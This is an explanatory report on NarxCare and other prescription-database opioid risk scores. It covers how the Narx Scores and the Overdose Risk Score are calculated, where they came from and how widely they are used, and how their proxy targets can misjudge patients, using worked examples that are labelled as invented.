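# Opioid risk scores built on prescription records: proxy objectives and harm to patients

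## Prescription monitoring databases and the scores built on them

An opioid risk score is a number that software computes as a guide to how risky it would be to give a patient an opioid. In the United States, the most widely used scores draw on prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs), state databases that record the controlled drugs pharmacies dispense to each patient. NarxCare, made by the software company Bamboo Health, uses a patient's PDMP entries to compute and display a set of three-digit scores. A doctor may see them before writing a prescription, and a pharmacist may see them before filling one.

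Clinicians, lawyers and patients have argued about these scores for years. A prescriber wants to know what a particular drug will do to a patient, but the database holds only past pharmacy transactions. Some patients report that doctors refused them pain medication because of a score. Bamboo Health states in its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* that nobody should provide or withhold medication based on a score alone.

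### What a PDMP records and what it leaves out

Federal law sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use, and pharmacies do not dispense them. Schedules II to V contain the prescription drugs, in descending order of risk. These include opioid painkillers, sedatives such as alprazolam, and stimulants for attention deficit disorder. Each state decides which schedules its PDMP covers and who must report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, last updated in 2018.

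In Iowa, for example, pharmacies must report every Schedule II to V prescription within one business day. The counts in the Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) add up to about 5.2 million prescriptions for the year. The most common drug was a stimulant, dextroamphetamine, ahead of the opioid hydrocodone.

A typical entry lists the drug, quantity, date, prescriber and pharmacy. It doesn't show whether the patient took the pills, saved them or sold them. Heroin and illicitly made fentanyl don't appear because they never pass through a pharmacy. Diagnoses are missing too, so a cancer patient who sees four specialists can have much the same record as someone who collects pills from four doctors to resell. Bamboo Health says that mental illness, substance use conditions, lung, liver and kidney disease, and past overdoses may influence overdose death but are outside the PDMP data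 it uses.

*Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) reports that several states add criminal-justice histories to their PDMPs. Bamboo Health states that NarxCare has never contained criminal history.

### Opioids, dependence and dose

Opioids such as morphine, oxycodone and hydrocodone relieve pain by acting on receptors in the brain and spinal cord. They also slow breathing, which is how an overdose kills, and many sedatives slow it further.

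People who take an opioid every day for weeks often become physically dependent on it, meaning that their bodies adapt and they go into withdrawal if they stop suddenly. This happens even to patients who follow their doctor's directions exactly. Opioid use disorder (OUD) is the clinical diagnosis for harmful, hard-to-control opioid use, with signs such as craving and continued use despite the damage. A patient can be dependent without having OUD, and a long series of monthly refills in a PDMP could come from a patient with or without the disorder.

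Medication for opioid use disorder (MOUD) means treatment with buprenorphine, methadone or naltrexone. Buprenorphine and methadone are opioids and controlled substances. Pharmacies that dispense buprenorphine report it to the database as they would any other controlled drug. But the Congressional Research Service noted in 2018 that federally assisted treatment programs generally needed a patient's consent to report methadone or buprenorphine they dispensed themselves, because federal privacy rules protect addiction-treatment records. A patient who gets methadone from a clinic may therefore appear in the database to be taking no opioids.

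Opioids differ in strength, so clinicians convert doses to morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the dose of morphine with roughly the same effect. The usual factor for oxycodone is 1.5, so 20 milligrams of oxycodone a day equals 30 MME. NarxCare charts a patient's daily MME over two years, according to *How to Utilize NarxCare* (2020), which the company published under its earlier name, Appriss Health.

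### From paper files to a compulsory check

New York set up the first prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) in 1918 and abandoned it three years later. California followed in 1939. PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities* (2024), a survey by the federally funded training center for these programs, counts 16 that began between 1939 and 1999, 24 in the following decade and 14 since. There are now 54 programs, one in each of the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico. The early programs ran on paper and mainly supplied reports to law enforcement, according to *Optimal Implementation of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in the Emergency Department*.

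The rush after 2000 followed a surge in prescribing. American doctors wrote 76 million opioid prescriptions in 1991 and 250 million in 2010, according to *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking*. Some patients collected prescriptions from several doctors who didn't know about one another ("doctor shopping"), and a shared database was an obvious remedy. In 2002 Congress created the Harold Rogers grant program for PDMPs, which the Department of Justice administered. Drug companies, practitioners' organizations and advocacy groups had fought the early programs, and one dispute reached the US Supreme Court, according to PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Administrators Orientation Package* (2024). Missouri was the last state to set up a statewide database, which went online in December 2023, according to the Kansas City public radio station KCUR (2023).

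PDMP TTAC describes the primary objective of prescription monitoring programs as enforcing laws that secure access to necessary medicines while preventing diversion (the passing of prescription drugs to people other than the patient). A program that reduced diversion by keeping pain patients from their drugs would not meet the access part of that objective.

Before the law required it, only a small fraction of providers enrolled in prescription monitoring databases and looked patients up, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities*. By 2018, 41 states had laws requiring prescribers to check the database, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *When Are Prescribers Required to Use Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*. By 2024, 48 programs had this requirement, according to Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues (2025) in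 *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*.

The terms vary by state. Since October 2018, California has required a check before a patient's first prescription for a Schedule II, III or IV drug and at set intervals during treatment, according to PDMP TTAC's *Mandatory PDMP Use*. Federal law also requires checks through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Since October 2021, states have had to make sure that Medicaid providers check a patient's history before prescribing a controlled substance, under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to qualified prescription drug monitoring programs*.

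Compulsory checks take time, and software vendors offered to shorten them. PDMP TTAC found that 49 of the 54 programs had taken steps to connect their data to medical-record systems, pharmacy software or regional health-information networks. In Iowa, pharmacists made about 2.6 million queries through such a connection in 2025 and fewer than 100,000 through the PDMP's own website. The Iowa Board of Pharmacy explains that the connection also fetches data before anyone requests it, and that pharmacy software can use this data to put a patient's risk score in the pharmacy record. A pharmacist can therefore see the score without opening the list of prescriptions behind it.

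### Where NarxCare came from

James Huizenga, an emergency physician and software developer in Ohio, applied for a patent in September 2010 on a method for determining the risk of narcotics abuse. Kabella and colleagues pieced together much of the tool's history from internal documents that opioid companies released in legal settlements. They name the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents the state bodies that regulate pharmacists, as its first owner. In November 2014 the association's foundation sold the tool, then called NARxCHECK, to Appriss, a Kentucky technology firm that also served police and public-safety agencies. Appriss (2014) announced that the software would identify patients at higher risk of misusing controlled drugs. It also promised that physicians would provide medication without hesitation to people with a legitimate need.

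Appriss was meanwhile expanding into running the databases. In April 2015 it bought Optimum Technologies, which supplied Iowa's PDMP software, and in 2017 Iowa chose Appriss Health to build the replacement. The same company could now run a state's database and sell the state analysis of its contents. Appriss Health has been called Bamboo Health since 2021. Its sister business Appriss Insights, which dealt in criminal-justice intelligence, changed owners that year, and Bamboo Health says the two companies no longer have any ties.

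Much of the money for NarxCare has been public. Buonora and colleagues mention funds from state and federal justice departments. According to the Iowa Board of Pharmacy, Iowa pays $117,820 for the PDMP platform in the 2026 contract year. NarxCare is an optional extra that costs $186,000 a year, more than the platform itself. A grant from the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration covered that fee in 2025, and the program's administrator was still looking for a way to pay it in 2026.

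Funding also came from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. In January 2017 the governor of Virginia announced a $3.1 million grant from the company to connect medical records to the state's PDMP through NarxCare. Kabella and colleagues see this as part of an industry effort to blame the opioid crisis on misbehaving patients. Their evidence of industry backing through grants, lobbying and promotion is good, but they do not show that any manufacturer influenced the scoring formula.

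### How many states use it

According to Bamboo Health, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare. It also says that more than 40 states and territories employ it as their PDMP vendor, but that this does not necessarily mean they use NarxCare. Iowa's separate fees show that a state can buy the platform without the scores. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual v2.0* likewise describes NarxCare as something a state's PDMP administrator has to enable.

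Several papers give much higher numbers. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports NarxCare in 44 of the 54 PDMPs, citing the company's web page for state governments. That figure looks like the number of PDMPs that use the company as their vendor. Buonora and colleagues give "over 45 states". Kabella and colleagues give 52 of 54, citing Bamboo Health's *Annual Impact Report* (2025), but the report's "52 states and territories" covers the company's whole product range, including a crisis-line system and a service called OpenBeds. The word NarxCare does not appear in the report. The billion patient encounters a year that Buonora and colleagues associate with NarxCare is also a company-wide total in that report.

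This report uses the company's count of "more than 20" states because it is the only one of these state counts that the company gives for NarxCare itself. The figure is vague, and a vendor under criticism might have reasons to prefer a small number. It is harder to say how many people have a score, because the company gives no state-by-state breakdown for the pharmacy chains.

Other opioid scores draw on medical records, which do contain diagnoses. The Veterans Health Administration's Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) uses the agency's own records to estimate a patient's risk of an overdose- or suicide-related event. Epic, a large vendor of medical-record software, includes a different opioid risk score in its product.

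### Targets, proxies and errors

NarxCare displays two easily confused types of score. The three Narx Scores (narcotic, sedative and stimulant) rank a patient's exposure against that of other patients in the state's PDMP. The Overdose Risk Score (ORS) comes from a statistical model the company fitted to unintentional overdose deaths.

A model's target is the outcome its developers fit it to predict, as recorded in their data. The ORS's target is overdose death, but the Narx Scores have no target because their calculation uses no outcome. Often what matters is hard to measure, so developers choose a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective, as the target. Overdose death among past patients is a proxy if the real question is how a prescription will affect the current patient.

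Whatever outcome a score is meant to predict, people who test it usually pick a cutoff, flag every patient above it and count the mistakes. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients go on to have the outcome.

| | Has the outcome | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole scored population with the outcome, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the score does not flag, here 8,910 of 9,900, or 90%. A pharmacist looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Although sensitivity and specificity are fairly high, the PPV is only 80 of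 1,070, or about 7.5%, so about twelve in every thirteen flags are false alarms.

If the outcome were ten times rarer and the score's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, ten patients would have the outcome. The score would flag eight of them and 999 of the other 9,990, so the PPV would drop to 0.8%.

Overdose death is rarer still in the general population. McElfresh and colleagues report 106,699 drug overdose deaths in the United States in 2021, or about 3 per 10,000 residents. The rate may well be higher among people with PDMP entries, since they are not a cross-section of the country, but it would have to be about thirty times higher to reach the 1% in the table.

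## How the Narx Scores and the Overdose Risk Score are calculated

The Narx Scores and the Overdose Risk Score (ORS) both range from 000 to 999, but only the Narx Scores are simple to calculate. Each Narx Score is an average of rankings, and anyone with the patient's record and the state's reference tables could calculate it with basic arithmetic.

### Counting and ranking

According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), the software first counts the patient's prescribers, the pharmacies that filled the prescriptions and the days on which prescriptions overlapped. For the narcotic score, it also adds up the opioid dose in MME and any sedative dose in lorazepam milligram equivalents (LME), the corresponding scale for sedatives. The stimulant score uses days' supply instead of dose.

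According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024), overlapping days count only when different prescribers wrote the prescriptions. If one doctor prescribes both a slow-release opioid and a fast-acting one for flare-ups, the days on which they overlap therefore do not count.

The software makes each count over four periods: the last two months, six months, one year and two years. A prescription filled last week counts in all four, while one filled 18 months ago counts only in the longest. (One list in the 2023 document gives the periods as two months, six months, 180 days and 365 days, which can't be right because six months and 180 days are the same thing. The company corrected it that December.)

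Next, the software uses a reference table to convert each count to a value from 0 to 99. Bamboo Health built these tables from data on the patients in each state's PDMP, so the value is roughly a percentile. In the company's illustration, three patients received 160, 1,050 and 4,800 MME over the past 60 days, and their values are 20, 65 and 90. The third patient, who averages 80 MME a day, has received more opioid than 90% of the other patients in the state's database.

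Ranking changes the distances between patients. The first two patients differ by 890 MME and 45 points, while the second and third differ by 3,750 MME but only 25 points. Near the top of the scale, a large difference in dose changes the score very little.

The tables also differ by state, so an identical set of prescriptions may rank higher in a state where doctors prescribe less. In *About NarxCare*, a leaflet for patients, Appriss Health promised to treat the data the same way wherever a patient lives, and it does use the same formula in every state.

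The 2024 manual includes example tables for prescribers and pharmacies. These are some of the values, with averages added:

| Count in the period | 2 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prescriber | 19 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 prescribers | 85 | 57 | 43 | 30 | 54 |
| 1 pharmacy | 25 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 pharmacies | 99 | 76 | 62 | 49 | 72 |

The same count gets a lower value over a longer period, because six prescribers in two years is less unusual than six in two months. A prescription therefore adds less to the score as it ages. A patient who saw one prescriber 18 months ago and none since has values of 0, 0, 0 and 6, which average 1.5.

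### The company's worked example

Bamboo Health calculates the narcotic score of a hypothetical patient who has seen 15 prescribers in a year. The table shows the values on a scale from 0 to 99, with the raw counts in parentheses.

| Factor | 2 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | Average | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 85 (6) | 76 (9) | 84 (15) | 64 (15) | 77 | 1 | 77 |
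| Pharmacies | 78 (4) | 56 (4) | 62 (6) | 49 (6) | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose, MME | 74 (1,640) | 87 (5,408) | 88 (7,358) | 87 (7,364) | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose, LME | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 41 (17) | 70 (55) | 64 (65) | 52 (65) | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | | | | | 8 | 504 |

The software averages each row over the four periods and multiplies the average by the row's weight. It adds up the products to get 504, then divides by 8, the sum of the weights, to get 63. It then appends the number of active opioid prescriptions, two for this patient, as the last digit, making a narcotic score of 632.

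The 63 is an average of percentiles, so it isn't the patient's own percentile, although Bamboo Health at one point calls these digits a "two-digit percentile score". Few patients rank high on every factor at once, so a patient with an average of 63 ranks far above the 63rd percentile. In one state's data from 2017 to 2023, 78% of patients scored below about 200, and only about 1% scored 600 or more. The patient with 632 is therefore somewhere around the top 1%.

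The last digit can also mislead, because it counts active prescriptions while the first two digits reflect an average. A patient with a score of 510 has a slightly higher average than a patient with 509, but has no active prescriptions instead of nine.

Opioid and sedative doses together make up half the weight. Bamboo Health calls this half "consumption" and groups prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps as "behaviors". High consumption with low behaviors produces a mid-range score, and so does the reverse. If the patient in the example had an average dose value of 20 instead of 84, the sum would fall to 312 and the score to about 390. A patient with one doctor and a high dose would get a similar score, as the next calculation shows. Bamboo Health acknowledges that different patterns can produce the same score and tells clinicians to look at the prescriptions themselves.

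### One doctor, one pharmacy and a high dose

A hypothetical woman with chronic pain has had the same doctor, pharmacy and high opioid dose for years. The manual's example values average 11 for one prescriber and 16 for one pharmacy. She has no overlaps because only one doctor prescribes for her, and she takes no sedatives. Her dose value, invented for this example, is the maximum of 99 in all four periods.

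Her sum is 11 + 16 + (3 × 99) = 324. Dividing by 8 gives 40.5, so with one active prescription her score is 401 or 411, depending on how the software rounds. With these values, opioid dose alone cannot raise her score above 500. If her dose value were 90, roughly that of the patient on 80 MME a day, she would score 371.

This agrees with Bamboo Health's statement to clinicians that patients who receive large amounts in line with guidelines, from a single provider and a single pharmacy, will have scores between 200 and 500. *About NarxCare* likewise places patients with well-managed chronic conditions in the lower half of the range, even at very high doses. But a score in the lower half of the range can still be higher than most patients' scores. In the state distribution above, about 90% of patients score below 400, so a score of 411 puts her in the top tenth.

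An older slide set, *Narx Score Tutorial*, assigns half of the weight to MME alone, which would raise her score to about 520. The slide is probably loosely worded, because the worked example reaches one half only by counting opioid and sedative doses together.

She could also reach 500 by taking a sedative from the same doctor. If the sedative's value averages 76 or more, her sum reaches 400 and the first two digits of her score become 50. At the maximum sedative value, she would score about 530.

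Or suppose she takes no sedatives but attends a clinic where whichever doctor is on duty signs the monthly refill. She might see two prescribers in two months, four in six months and six in all. The manual's values for those counts average 37.5, which brings her score to about 440. The manual also warns that prescriptions can overlap by a day or two when prescribers belong to the same practice. If every refill overlaps the last by two days, her overlap value averages about 23, estimated by linear interpolation between the manual's table and its worked example. Her score is then about 500, although she uses one clinic and one pharmacy and her dose has not changed. Bamboo Health describes scores above 500 as those of patients with many providers and frequent overlaps.

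One of Bamboo Health's examples is a man with mild back pain who has seen 17 prescribers in a year and has a narcotic score of 671. The company notes that patients can see many prescribers when a clinic is staffed by several providers, or when they have trouble getting care and turn to urgent care centers and emergency departments.

Averaging over two years also makes the score slow to fall. Suppose the woman who scored 371 cuts her dose by more than three quarters, from 80 MME a day to 17.5. After two months, her two-month dose value has dropped from 90 to 65. If her values for the longer periods have barely changed, her score is about 351. It would fall to about 281 only once the value was 65 in every period.

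### A narcotic score for a patient who never received an opioid

Bamboo Health describes a 46-year-old woman with chronic anxiety who takes benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The database has no record of a pharmacy ever dispensing an opioid to her, but her narcotic score is 30, the same as her sedative score.

The company calls this an "awareness value". Opioids and sedatives are more dangerous together than apart, so the narcotic score includes sedative doses to warn a doctor who is considering an opioid. Patients who take only opioids get a sedative score for the same reason.

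In the worked example, sedative dose has a weight of 1 out of 8, so at its maximum it would add about 12 to the first two digits, or 120 points to the displayed narcotic score. The warning is medically sensible, but it means that a score labelled "narcotic" can be above zero without any narcotics. A clinician could mistake a score of 120 for a sign of past opioid use. The final zero in this woman's score shows that she has no active opioid prescription, but only to a clinician who knows how to read it. The 2024 manual leaves out her case but keeps the sedative term in the calculation.

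A score of 000 is also ambiguous. In another of Bamboo Health's examples, an 18-year-old basketball player with a sprained ankle has three zeros, and the company suggests that a controlled drug might be his first. But according to NarxCare's help page, 000 also appears when the data needed for a score are missing, and in that case it does not mean the patient has had no exposure.

### How the ORS turns a record into a number

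The ORS uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Bamboo Health took the PDMP records of people who had died of an unintentional overdose, along with those of a much larger group who had not. The method then finds the set of weights that best separates the two groups. For a model with nine inputs, the equation looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

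Each x is an input, such as the number of pharmacies a patient used. Each b is a coefficient, the weight the method finds for that input, and b₀ is a starting value that applies to everyone. On the left, p is the probability that a person with this record belongs to the group who died, and p / (1 − p) expresses it as odds. For example, a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

Because the left side is a logarithm, adding to an input multiplies the odds. If the coefficient for pharmacies were 0.2 (an invented figure), each extra pharmacy would multiply the odds of overdose death by about 1.22, and five extra would multiply them by about 2.7. The increase would be the same whether the patient used more pharmacies to get extra pills or because the usual one kept running out of stock, since the input is only a count of pharmacies.

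The value p can rank patients by risk, but it isn't a patient's actual chance of dying, because the developers chose how many living patients to compare with those who died.

The software then converts the result to a three-digit score. According to *Overdose Risk Score*, an older tutorial, the designers wanted the risk of death to double about every 100 points. Patients scoring 900 to 990 were more than 300 times as likely to die of an overdose as patients scoring below 200. The company's 2023 and 2024 documents list the inputs but not the coefficients or conversion formula, so a doctor cannot use them to recompute a patient's ORS.

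### The nine inputs of version 1

The older tutorial describes a search through more than 70 PDMP variables. The version of the ORS in general use in September 2023 had nine inputs, which Bamboo Health lists from the most to the least important:

1. Total MME in the last year
2. Number of pharmacies that filled opioid or sedative prescriptions in the last two years
3. Total MME in the last two years
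4. Prescriptions above 120 MME a day in the last two years
5. Total sedative dose in the last two years
6. Number of prescribers of opioids or sedatives in the last two years
7. Total sedative dose from a year or more ago
8. Total MME from a year or more ago
9. Number of prescribers of opioids or sedatives in the last 180 days

The first input has a weight of about 25% to 30%, and the last three have less than 1% each. Bamboo Health gives no figures for the five in between and doesn't explain how it arrived at the percentages. The method matters because the inputs come in different units, so a coefficient per milligram can't be compared directly with a coefficient per pharmacy.

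The inputs also overlap heavily. Opioid dose appears in four of the nine, and an opioid prescription from last month counts toward both the one-year and two-year totals, and a third time if it exceeds 120 MME a day. Because the inputs are correlated, it is hard to tell from a regression which of them is responsible for the association with death, so the order of the list is only a rough guide. The totals include MOUD doses, which can raise the scores of patients in treatment for addiction.

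Version 1 of the ORS does not count stimulants or overlapping prescriptions, and the latter make up a quarter of the weighting in a narcotic Narx Score. A patient can therefore have a high score of one kind and a low score of the other. According to the tutorial, some patients with heavy use have a low ORS, typically because they are taking a high dose properly, while certain patterns of low use are risky. The tutorial also notes that the ORS can stay high after a patient has had no use for a year. Two-year totals would have that effect because they still include drugs from the year before.

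### Version 2

Bamboo Health had been developing a second version of the Overdose Risk Score (ORS) since 2021. By September 2023 some users had it, and the company encouraged the others to ask about switching. That December it revised its documentation to cover what it called the newest ORS model. The 2024 manual lists ten inputs, and Bamboo Health's website gives the same number.

| Input | Weight |
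|---|---|
| History of MOUD | 30.41% |
| Number of high-risk dispensations in the last year | 18.92% |
| Male gender | 15.82% |
| Number of pharmacies that filled opioids or sedatives in the last year | 10.10% |
| Age | under 1% to 6.28% |
| Overlapping opioid or sedative dispensations in the last year | 6.05% |
| More than six opioid dispensations in the last year | 4.92% |
| Overlapping opioid and benzodiazepine dispensations in the last year | under 1% |
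| Days' supply of short-acting opioids in the last year | under 1% |
| Pattern of chronic opioid use (lowers the score) | under 1% |

These weights add up to at most about 95%, even with the highest figure for age. The rest may belong to other age bands, because the manual gives a range for age instead of a single number.

Total dose, the most important input in version 1, is no longer an input. Dose still affects the score through "high-risk dispensations", which include any opioid prescription above 120 MME a day. The category also includes all OxyContin, fentanyl patches, extended-release morphine, methadone and buprenorphine, whatever the dose. A patient who refills a low dose of extended-release morphine every month has twelve high-risk dispensations in a year. Buprenorphine for opioid use disorder counts toward both of the most heavily weighted inputs.

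Chronic opioid use now slightly lowers a patient's score. But a patient who refills an opioid every month also has more than six dispensations a year, a factor that raises the score and has at least five times the weight.

The biggest change from version 1 is the use of age and gender. The manual gives the example of a 56-year-old man whose only dispensation in the past year was testosterone, a controlled drug that is neither an opioid nor a sedative. His ORS is 320, higher than the scores of just over half the people in the company's training data. Bamboo Health attributes the score to his age and gender. The manual's other example is a 33-year-old man with four benzodiazepine dispensations from two pharmacies in two years. He scores 380, and the company again lists age and gender as factors, along with the number of pharmacies.

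Men die of overdoses more often than women, and middle-aged people more often than the young or the old. Gender and age are therefore useful to a model built only to separate people who died from people who didn't. They help a prescriber less, because a patient's gender and age are the same whether or not the patient takes the drug. Using them also contradicts *About NarxCare*, a leaflet predating version 2 in which Appriss Health told patients that the scores treat everyone's data alike regardless of age or sex.

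It is unclear how the company obtained these two weights. According to the manual, the people who died and the comparison patients in the training sample were matched by age and gender. Both groups would then have the same mix of men and women, so the sample cannot show that men are at higher risk. The manual's description of the sample is almost word for word the same as the description of version 1 in the 2023 document. The company may have changed the sample for version 2 without updating the description.

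Bamboo Health has also changed how it describes the ORS. In 2023 it called the score an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death" and more predictive than any single factor. It now states that the ORS does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose. *Understanding NarxCare* (2025) describes a correlation between patient characteristics, dispensing history and the risk of unintentional overdose. The ORS is still a logistic regression fitted to deaths, so a high score means that a patient's record resembles those of people who died, though the company is right that a score cannot be used to tell which patient will die.

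Clinicians see the newer ORS with a label of "below average", "average" or "above average". Bamboo Health set the cutoffs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of about 3 million patients in a Mid-Atlantic state in 2020 and 2021, so a quarter of those patients would be "above average". Below the label, a list of "Key Contributing Factors" shows the patient's MOUD history, high-risk dispensations, age and gender, number of pharmacies, and days of overlap between opioids and benzodiazepines. Days of overlap has a weight of less than 1%. The list omits two inputs with larger weights, overlapping opioid or sedative dispensations (6.05%) and more than six opioid dispensations (4.92%).

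## What the scores measure and what a prescribing decision needs

A doctor deciding whether to renew an opioid prescription needs to know how the patient would fare with the drug and without it. Neither type of NarxCare score estimates this. The Narx Scores compare a patient's prescription history with other people's, and the Overdose Risk Score (ORS) reflects how closely that history resembles the histories of people who died of an overdose.

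### What each score estimates

Bamboo Health accurately describes the Narx Scores as "descriptive statistics". The company chose factors that earlier studies had linked to overdose, but it did not fit the scores to any outcome. The scores are also relative to other patients. If every doctor in a state halved every patient's dose and the company then rebuilt its reference tables, the patients' dose rankings would stay the same, however safe the doses had become.

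The company has not always distinguished exposure from risk. In a product sheet, Appriss Health (2019) equated higher Narx Scores with higher risk. In 2023 Bamboo Health called the factors behind the scores "literature-based risk factors", but in its 2024 manual it called them "literature-based exposures".

Bamboo Health fitted version 1 of the ORS to more than 5,000 unintentional overdose deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. This target excludes suicides, and a patient who lost access to pain treatment and died by suicide could have been in the comparison group of patients who had not died of an overdose. STORM, the veterans' model, does include suicide-related events.

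Other models predict different outcomes. Epic's opioid risk score estimates the chance of an opioid use disorder (OUD) diagnosis or an overdose within 12 months, the outcome used in *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026). Reps, Cepeda and Ryan (2020), in *Wisdom of the CROUD*, predicted recorded diagnoses of drug abuse or dependency in the year after a patient's first opioid. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, used the start of medication for OUD (MOUD) as a prediction target in California's PDMP. The model in *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* predicts new long-term opioid use, which is not necessarily a harm.

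### The quantity a prescriber needs

Let x stand for everything the doctor knows about the patient, and H for the total harm the patient will suffer over the next year. The doctor needs to know the difference

Δ(x) = E[H if the doctor prescribes | x] − E[H if the doctor refuses | x]

where E is the expected value, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If Δ is negative, prescribing is the less harmful choice. H has to include overdose, addiction and side effects, but also untreated pain, withdrawal, suicide and the consequences of turning to illicit drugs. Pain relief enters the formula as pain avoided.

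No database contains Δ, because each patient either gets the prescription or doesn't. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing patients who get the prescription with patients who don't, ideally in a randomized trial, and fitting a model to past deaths doesn't involve that comparison.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also asks doctors to weigh benefits and risks for the individual patient in its guideline on opioids for pain (CDC, 2022). It adds that its dosage recommendations apply to starting an opioid or raising the dose, and that reducing a dose carries different benefits and risks. A doctor's refusal to prescribe an opioid may send a dependent patient into withdrawal, but not a patient who has never taken one.

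Overdose risk can also change during treatment. The CDC cites a study in which patients on extended-release or long-acting opioids had a higher risk of overdose than those on immediate-release opioids, especially in the first two weeks, and the gap narrowed with longer use. But in version 2 of the ORS, a year of safe refills of extended-release morphine adds more to the score than a first prescription filled last week.

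Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the general problem target specification bias, which arises when the outcome in a model's data differs from the outcome the decision-maker has in mind. More careful record-keeping doesn't remove this bias, because even entirely accurate records may describe the wrong outcome.

Tal's example comes from a project in the 1990s to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to the hospital. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network on records of which patients had died. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as higher risk about 86% of the time. But another algorithm, trained on the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Physicians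 explained that this was probably because they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that relied on it would have given low priority to patients who urgently needed a bed.

Past treatment affects the ORS data in a similar way. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's high-dose prescription, and eight months later the patient dies after taking illicit fentanyl. The patient's two-year dose total is still large, so in version 1 this death would strengthen the association between high prescribed doses and overdose, even though the prescription had already stopped.

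### Two patients with the same predicted risk

All the numbers in this example are invented. A woman has taken a prescribed opioid every day for six years and is physically dependent on it. A man takes opioids occasionally for back pain, is not dependent on them, and drinks heavily. Their PDMP records produce the same ORS. In the past, doctors prescribed opioids to 90% of patients like her and 90% of patients like him, and refused the rest.

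| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of overdose death within a year if the doctor prescribes | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Risk if the doctor refuses | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Average risk among similar past patients | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Effect of prescribing, in percentage points | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The average risk is 0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 2.0% = 1.1% for patients like the woman and 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 1.1% for patients like the man. A model fitted to deaths can at best reproduce these averages. If the typical patient's risk were 0.1%, the model would correctly place both people at eleven times the typical risk. But refusing the prescription would lower the man's risk from 1.2% to 0.2% and raise the woman's from 1.0% to 2.0%. Her risk would rise because some patients in her position would replace their tablets with illicit opioids of unknown strength.

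Overdose death is only one part of H. The next table adds other harms for the woman, weighted on a scale where a death counts as 100. Multiplying each harm's weight by its probability gives the expected harm.

| Harm | Weight | Chance if prescribed | Chance if refused | Expected harm if prescribed | Expected harm if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose death | 100 | 1% | 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
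| Suicide | 100 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nonfatal harm from illicit opioids | 10 | 2% | 12% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Severe withdrawal | 1 | 10% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A year of severe pain | 10 | 30% | 80% | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Side effects | 2 | 50% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 5.5 | 12.5 |

For her, Δ is 5.5 − 12.5 = −7, so prescribing is much the better choice despite her high predicted risk.

A skeptical doctor could object that pain accounts for 5 of those 7 points. According to the CDC, no robust evidence shows that long-term opioid use improves pain or function. If severe pain were equally likely with or without the prescription, Δ would shrink to −2. If refusal also left her risk of overdose death and her use of illicit opioids unchanged, Δ would be zero. The right decision therefore depends on how refusal affects patients like her. Studies of tapering address that question, but the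 ORS includes no estimate of the effect.

### What a pharmacy record stands for

The inputs are proxies too. NarxCare's reports contain nothing about how patients use the drugs they receive, as Bamboo Health acknowledges.

A score fitted to patients' own deaths also leaves out the danger that their prescriptions pose to other members of the household. To build the ORS, Bamboo Health used a name-matching system to link people who had died to their own prescriptions. If a teenager died after taking a grandmother's leftover oxycodone, the system would look for the teenager's prescriptions and still count the grandmother as a living patient. The CDC advises doctors to discuss this danger before prescribing.

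A high number of prescribers can reflect doctor shopping or a clinic with several doctors. According to *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023), it can also reflect a serious illness that takes several doctors to treat. Refused care can increase the number too, because a patient whose doctor turns her away may have to find another. The additional prescriber on her record can then raise the score that the next doctor sees.

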